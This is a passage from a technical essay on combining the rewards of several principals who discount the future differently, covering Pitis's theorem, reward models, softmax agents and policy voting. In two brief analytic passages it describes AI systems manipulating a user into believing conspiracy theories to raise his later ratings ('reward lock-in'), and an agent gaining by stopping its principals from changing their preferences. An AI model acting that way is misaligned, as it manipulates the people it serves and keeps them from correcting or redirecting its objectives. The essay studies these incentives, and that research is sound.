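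Historical discounting has a similar benefit. In the play-and-work example, the weight of play cannot fall below $1-\eta$, so a table of fixed size can cover all the weights to any chosen precision. But Kumar and Yeoh's agent records what people have received and favors those who are behind, whereas Pitis's weights depend on the principals' discount factors. Under Pitis's weights, a principal who has received nothing loses influence as fast as an equally impatient one who has received a great deal.

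Kumar and Yeoh also consider people who arrive late. Alice is alone for ten steps before Bob joins, and each step provides one item, worth 1 to either of them. An agent that equalises full totals gives Bob the next ten items. They point out that this could be unfair to Alice, who took nothing from Bob while he was absent. With $\gamma_p = 0.9$, Bob gets only the next five items before Alice receives another.

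### Principals who join, leave or change their minds

A principal who joins after the agent's weights have accumulated needs a starting weight, which the principals' discount factors do not determine. Suppose the boat owner, with a discount factor of 0.5, sells the boat after ten years to an equally impatient buyer. If the buyer inherits the seller's weight, it is 0.0028 times the council's. If the buyer instead counts as a new principal and starts with the same weight as the council, the manager's priorities change abruptly at the sale, and any owner could regain influence by selling the boat to a cousin. Inheriting the weight prevents this, but leaves the buyer with less influence because of benefits that the seller enjoyed. A lower sale price could compensate the buyer, as long as the buyer knew about the weight.

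Giving every newcomer a weight of 1 is not neutral either. If $\gamma_\Sigma$ is 0.9, the council's weight after ten years is still 1, and the newcomer has an equal say. If $\gamma_\Sigma$ is 1, the council's weight has fallen to 0.35, and the newcomer has almost three times as much say.

Millner and Heal's ethical proposal for the oil field avoids this problem by assigning weights to future citizens from the beginning. Each person's utility counts only while they are alive and is discounted from their birth. Planned arrivals and departures then cause no inconsistency, but unplanned ones do, and a patient principal who leaves early can lose a lot. Suppose the household robot amuses the tenant first, and the owner sells the house before the robot starts on the roof. The owner has given up the robot's early work and gets nothing in return.

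Principals who stay may change too. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), a paper on how people's preferences shift as they deal with AI systems, cites long-term studies in which adults became more self-controlled and more future-oriented as they aged. An agent that keeps using the discount factor someone had at 25 may therefore serve that person badly at 50.

Using current preferences instead creates a different problem if the agent can influence them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob at first rates this at −100, but once he believes the theories he rates each further exposure at +100. If the system maximises the sum of the ratings Bob gives at each step, over more than two steps, it will convert him. If it maximises his initial preferences, it will leave him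 alone if he doesn't yet believe the theories, but will keep showing them to him forever if he already does. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". They compared eight ways of defining the objective and found that each either encouraged unwanted influence or was so cautious that the system would often do nothing.

Historical discounting avoids the first problem if the agent always plans with its current weights, because it then gets no credit for satisfying preferences that its principals don't yet have. But an agent that foresees the fresh weights has a reason to prevent the change. In Pitis's example, every plan that accommodates the new objective is worth less than 3.200 at the first step. With $\eta = 0.90$, an agent that could stop its principals from changing their minds would gain 0.095, measured by its starting preferences.

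## What follows for agents trained on one scalar reward

An agent that shifts weight between its principals has to keep each principal's rewards separate until it acts. Most reinforcement learning agents can't do this because they receive a single number at each step, a *scalar* reward, and the designer has decided in advance how much each principal contributes to it.

### Whether one number is enough

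*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximise reward. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2022) disputed the assumption that this reward can be a single number and argued for rewards with several components.

Pitis's theorem concerns the preferences a reward can represent, so it does not refute Silver and colleagues, whose hypothesis concerns the abilities an agent develops by maximising a reward. The theorem bears more directly on the computer scientist Richard Sutton's older *reward hypothesis*, which holds that any goal amounts to maximising an expected sum of scalar rewards. Pitis writes that the theorem pushes this hypothesis "to its limits". In general, no scalar reward on the original state can represent the combined objective, but a scalar reward can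 represent it exactly once the state includes the accumulated weights.

The agent needs only that number, but the designer needs each principal's reward separately to compute it. Suppose the fishery's log records only a combined reward of 0.8 for this year. Nobody can tell whether the owner contributed 0.7 or 0.1, so nobody can work out what the same catch should earn next year, when the owner's weight is lower. Vamplew and colleagues' preference for several components is therefore good advice about what to record, even if the agent is trained on one number.

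### Other tasks that no Markovian reward expresses

Markovian rewards also fail for reasons unrelated to patience. Abel and Ho restate a 2021 theorem by Abel and colleagues that Markovian rewards cannot express every task that sorts policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones. A reward expresses such a task if every acceptable policy has a higher value from the start than every unacceptable one.

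For example, suppose a crew fishes the north bay and the south bay in turn and has room for only one kind of gear. It may use nets in both bays or lines in both, but must not mix them. Under a Markovian reward, the value of a policy is a term for the gear in the north plus a term for the gear in the south, so

$$V(\text{nets, nets}) + V(\text{lines, lines}) = V(\text{nets, lines}) + V(\text{lines, nets}).$$

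Both policies on the left would have to be worth more than both on the right, which is impossible. This task has one principal and one discount factor. It fails because the correct choice in one bay depends on the choice in the other, so the task itself requires memory.

Skalse and Abate study objectives such as helping the worst-off principal, along with risk aversion and *modal* tasks. A risk-averse person might prefer a certain return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing. Modal tasks depend on what the agent could have done, such as "you should always be able to return to the start". Skalse and Abate prove that Markovian rewards can't express most tasks of these kinds. Pitis's result is more troubling for designers because it concerns plain weighted sums. A Markovian reward can express these when everyone shares a discount factor, but it can't always do so when the discount factors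 differ.

Another approach keeps the state and the reward function fixed and changes how the agent combines rewards over time. *Recursive Reward Aggregation* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the discounted sum with other quantities that an agent can compute one reward at a time, such as the discounted maximum or the Sharpe ratio, which compares the average return with its volatility. The method can track several running values at once.

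This method can correctly value any fixed plan for the hotel owned by Alice and Bob. Since both receive the same payments, one running number could discount them at Alice's rate and another at Bob's, and the sum would be the plan's value. But an agent that uses this sum to choose again each January still decides to wait two more years, because the running numbers summarise only the rewards still to come, not how much time has already passed.

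### Reward models fitted to pooled judgments

Developers of language models often show people pairs of outputs, ask which is better, and fit a *reward model* that predicts the answers. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) explain in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* that the usual method assumes the answers reflect a single scalar utility. In the *Bradley–Terry model*, a judge with values $V_i$ prefers $A$ to $B$ with probability $\sigma(V_i(A) - V_i(B))$, where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$.

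Now suppose $n$ judges with different values each label an equal share of the pairs. When the differences in value are small, $\sigma(x)$ is close to $\tfrac12 + \tfrac{x}{4}$, so the share of labels in favor of $A$ is approximately

$$\frac12 + \frac{1}{4n}\sum_i \left[V_i(A) - V_i(B)\right].$$

The pool therefore behaves roughly like a single judge who adds up everyone's values with equal weights. The approximation fails when differences are large, because a strong preference still produces only one label. When it holds, pooling leads to the same weighted sum as Harsanyi's theorem and the same problem with time.

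Suppose half the judges have the play objective from the Procrastinator's Peril and half have the work objective. They compare "start work at step two" with "play at step two, then work". Some judge at step one and include the step of play that precedes each plan. Others judge at step two and consider only the remaining steps.

| When they judge | Play judges for starting work | Work judges for starting work | All labels |
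|---|---|---|---|
| At step one | 44% | 57% | 50.2% |
| At step two | 38% | 57% | 47.6% |

The majority changes sides between the two steps, but a Markovian reward with a positive discount factor must rank the two plans the same way at both, so it can't match both majorities. Developers could easily miss the change, because they would need several thousand labels of each kind to distinguish 50.2% from 47.6% reliably. If they collect only labels that compare plans from the current step onward, the data won't show the contradiction, but the reward model will learn to favor play at every step.

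Drago and colleagues let a judge mark two outputs as incomparable when each is better on a different objective, such as speed and safety in driving. From these labels they infer a reward with several components. This would help when one person is torn between objectives. When each person in a pool knows what they want, nobody needs the extra label, and the conflict shows up only as disagreement between judges, which a developer can detect by recording who gave each label. The method is also harder to fit. They prove that with two or more objectives, no model that meets their basic requirements gives a *convex* fitting problem, one where every local optimum is also the best overall.

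### When differences in patience matter

If a model writes one answer, receives one score and then stops, the principals' discount factors don't affect how to combine their scores. There are no later decisions to weigh, so a weighted sum is enough.

Repeated answers are a different case from single answers if the scores take the future into account. Suppose a household asks an assistant every morning what its robot should do, and the tenant and the owner score the answers as in the Procrastinator's Peril. The assistant then recommends play every morning, and the roof stays broken even though every answer gets the highest available score.

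When an agent carries out a long task, how far its principals' relative weights shift depends on how much time passes rather than how many actions it takes. Suppose two people discount at 0.5 and 0.9 per year. The ratio of their weights then changes by 0.16% in a day, about 5% in a month and a factor of 5.8 in three years. This is negligible for an agent that takes a thousand actions in one afternoon, but not for one that maintains a company's software for years. Deadlines can make the shift much faster. If a manager with a demonstration on Friday discounts at 0.5 per day and the engineers who will maintain the code discount at 0.99 per day, the manager's weight relative to the engineers' falls to 3% of its starting value in five days.

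### Agents that choose at random

The theorem concerns preferences, which rank one option above another, but language models choose their words by sampling from probabilities. Pitis extends the result to such agents by starting from the probabilities. The extension assumes *Luce's choice axiom*, which says that the odds between two options don't depend on what else is available. Each option $a$ then has a positive number $\Omega(a)$, and the agent chooses it with probability proportional to that number. Pitis defines the option with the larger number as preferred and sets $V(a) = k\log\Omega(a)$, which gives

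$$p(a) = \frac{e^{V(a)/k}}{\sum_b e^{V(b)/k}}.$$

This is the *softmax* rule, also called a Boltzmann policy, and a larger $k$ makes the choices more random. Designers who combine such policies commonly add up the values, as Harsanyi's theorem requires. Pitis argues that their use of these values in practice also satisfies time consistency and the four conditions for choice under risk. The impossibility result therefore applies whenever the objectives they combine may have different discount factors.

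Pitis calls this extension practical, not normative, because it describes how designers build agents and doesn't show that a rational agent should choose this way. Luce's axiom has simple counterexamples. Someone who is equally likely to choose nets or lines should not become twice as likely to choose nets as lines because the shop offers a second, identical set of nets. Choosing in proportion to probabilities can also be irrational. If a light turns green 70% of the time, someone who guesses green 70% of the time is right in 58% of cases, while someone who always guesses green is right in 70%.

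Random choice also changes the role of the aggregate discount factor $\gamma_\Sigma$. For an agent that always takes the best action, $\gamma_\Sigma$ affects only the scale of the values, but a softmax agent's behavior depends on that scale. The table shows this agent's chance of playing in the Procrastinator's Peril with $k = 0.1$, if it compares playing now with working now and expects to work forever afterwards.

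| Weights | First step | After 1 step | After 10 steps | After 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reset at every step | 88% | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| Accumulated, $\gamma_\Sigma = 1$ | 88% | 45% | 26% | 47% |
| Accumulated, $\gamma_\Sigma = 0.9$ | 88% | 44% | 5% | 5% |
| Accumulated, $\gamma_\Sigma = 0.5$ | 88% | 40% | 0% | 0% |

With $\gamma_\Sigma = 1$, the accumulated weights shrink until a softmax agent barely distinguishes work from play, and its choices drift towards 50/50. Setting $\gamma_\Sigma$ to the largest individual discount factor, 0.9, avoids this. The designer of such an agent therefore can't treat the value of $\gamma_\Sigma$ as a convention, because it affects the agent's behavior.

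### A training discount that nobody holds

One can object that the discount factor in reinforcement learning often has nothing to do with anyone's patience. Engineers set it to make training stable or to keep an agent from relying on uncertain estimates of the distant future. Pitis cites several studies that use it this way, and *What is your discount factor?* (Tasdighi Kalat, Sankaranarayanan and Trivedi, 2024) reports that practitioners have no agreed way to choose it.

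The objection is right about many single-objective tasks. If the principals are equally patient, or care only about a final result that arrives at the same time under every plan, the training discount is an engineering choice and the theorem poses no problem. But when principals differ in patience, a common training discount overrides their preferences. In the Procrastinator's Peril, the usual method adds the two rewards and discounts the total at, for example, 0.99. Play then earns 0.5 at every step and work earns 0.3, so the agent plays forever. Any other common discount factor gives the same result. The agent is consistent, because it never plans to work and so never reverses a plan. But by the principals' own values, its plan is worth 1.00 when a plan worth 3.20 was available.

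*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) recommends fitting the reward with the discount factor people used when they judged the examples, then training the agent with the same factor. Otherwise, the learned reward may not lead to the policies people wanted. The paper presents this advice as speculative. No single discount factor can satisfy it when the judges used different ones.

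### Agents that can read their own history

Language-model agents usually choose their next action with a record of the task in context, and a reward model can also read the whole transcript. A reward based on the transcript is non-Markovian in the original state, so the theorem doesn't rule it out.

However, an agent with access to the history may still not use it to weight the principals correctly. Suppose a reward model's input shows that the robot spent yesterday amusing the tenant. If people labelled the training examples by judging only future outcomes and weighting the principals equally, the labels don't link yesterday's play to a lower weight for the tenant today, so the model learns to ignore it. The transcript may also lack information needed to calculate the weights, such as the date the agent began serving these principals.

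Scoring whole transcripts can work if the score accounts for each principal's patience. For a task of $T$ steps, let $r_{i,t}$ be the reward of principal $i$ at step $t$, and give the agent one score at the end:

$$G = \sum_i w_i \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma_i^t\, r_{i,t}.$$

If training applies no further discount and the agent can see how many steps have passed, the policy with the highest expected score is the best plan for the principals over those $T$ steps. However, the agent must learn from a single number which of its many actions helped. Designers often make learning easier by splitting the score into rewards for individual steps. If those rewards depend only on the current state and action, the original problem returns. Pitis criticises reward-learning papers for making this assumption without stating it.

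The score also restarts with each new transcript. An agent that treats every task as a new episode resets the principals' weights between tasks, which amounts to Pitis's N-step commitment with $N$ equal to the length of a task. If the household starts a new conversation with its assistant every morning, an agreement between the principals lasts one day. Resetting may be a reasonable compromise, but episode length is usually set for technical reasons, not to decide how long the agreement should hold.

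### Learning the principals' discount factors

The correct weights depend on the principals' discount factors, which few people could state. Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues infer a discount factor from behavior. Suppose someone can choose between a single reward of 1 now and a reward of 1 at every later step. The delayed rewards are worth $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, so a person who waits has a discount factor of at least one half.

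In a larger decision process, each policy is optimal for certain ranges of discount factors. Richard Smallwood proved in 1966 that there are finitely many such ranges and that the optimal policies on either side of a boundary differ in only one state. Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues build on this result with an algorithm that changes the observed policy's action in one state at a time and solves for the discount factors at which the change makes no difference. The algorithm then checks which of these are true boundaries.

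One observed policy may reveal little about an agent's discount factor. In their example with four states and two actions, one policy is optimal for every discount factor from 0.38 to 0.91. They therefore simulated an agent that adapted to 20 environments in turn and kept only the discount factors that could explain all its policies. The agent's true discount factor was 0.9, and the method narrowed the estimate to between 0.87 and 0.91 in the worst of four simulations and to 0.90 in the best two.

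This precision is good, but small errors in the discount factor compound in the weights. After 20 steps, a principal with a discount factor of 0.87 has only about half the weight of one with 0.90. The simulations also assumed that the observer knows the rewards and sees the complete policy, and that the agent chooses perfectly. In the four-state example, another policy is optimal only for discount factors of at least 0.91. But if the person may fall up to 10% short of the best value, the same policy fits any discount factor from 0.09 up. Real people are rarely within 10% of optimal, so watching them act in a few situations will not be enough. In 2026, Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues published a follow-up on active elicitation, in which the observer changes the rewards to learn more.

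The task is harder when the rewards are also unknown. A tenant who never mends the roof may be impatient or may not care about its condition. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) infers a reward function and a separate discount factor for each of several experts, and finds that the data can determine both in many applications. But it assumes that the experts share one reward function, like doctors who agree on the aim of a treatment but differ in how quickly they want results. Principals with conflicting goals don't share one. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) studies people who may discount non-geometrically, such as hyperbolic discounters, and shows that their rewards can be only partly inferred from their behavior.

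Measured impatience may reflect calculation errors rather than a preference. People seem very impatient over short delays and much less so over long ones. In *Complexity and Time*, Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024) found nearly the same pattern in tasks that required similar calculations but involved no delay, and it grew stronger when they made the choices more complex. An agent that treated such answers as preferences could give a principal less weight because of that person's arithmetic mistakes.

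Questioning people together can also give a designer different answers from questioning them separately. The International Growth Centre (2024) describes a study of female community health workers in Pakistan, who divided up work over three weeks, both alone and in groups. The groups were more biased towards the present than the individuals, and differences in the members' discount rates and bargaining power helped to explain the bias. A designer who asks a group for its joint preference may therefore record an inconsistency that comes from combining the members' preferences, so asking each principal separately is better.

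### Voting on policies instead of adding rewards

Even with the right discount factors, a designer who adds up the principals' values needs a common scale for them. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) avoids this requirement by using voting rules, which need only each principal's ranking of the policies. Doubling one principal's rewards doesn't change that ranking.

There are too many policies to list, so Alamdari and colleagues represent each one by how often it takes each action in each state. Together, the policies form a geometric shape, and a principal's rank for a policy is the fraction of the shape's volume taken up by policies the principal likes less. One of their rules, based on the Borda count, chooses the policy with the highest total rank. Another, *quantile fairness*, makes the lowest rank that any principal gives the chosen policy as high as possible.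 In their experiments, quantile fairness gave especially fair results.

Their method assumes either a shared discount factor or long-run average rewards, and it considers only stationary policies, which depend only on the current state. This excludes a better policy in the Procrastinator's Peril. A stationary policy there plays with some fixed probability $p$. The play objective ranks it above a fraction $p$ of the alternatives and the work objective above a fraction $1-p$, so every policy has a total Borda score of 1 and the rule can't choose between them. Quantile fairness selects $p = 0.5$, which is worth 0.5 to the play objective and 1.5 to the work objective. Playing once and then working forever is worth the same to the play objective and 2.7 to the work objective, but the method doesn't consider it because it depends on what the agent did earlier.

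Adding a step counter to the state would let the principals vote for the plan to play once and then work. But if they vote again at the second step and consider only the future, they face the same options with the same rankings as before. Any voting rule that chose this plan the first time would choose it again, so they would play again instead of working. Voting removes the need for a common scale, but the principals still have to decide whether the first vote is binding.
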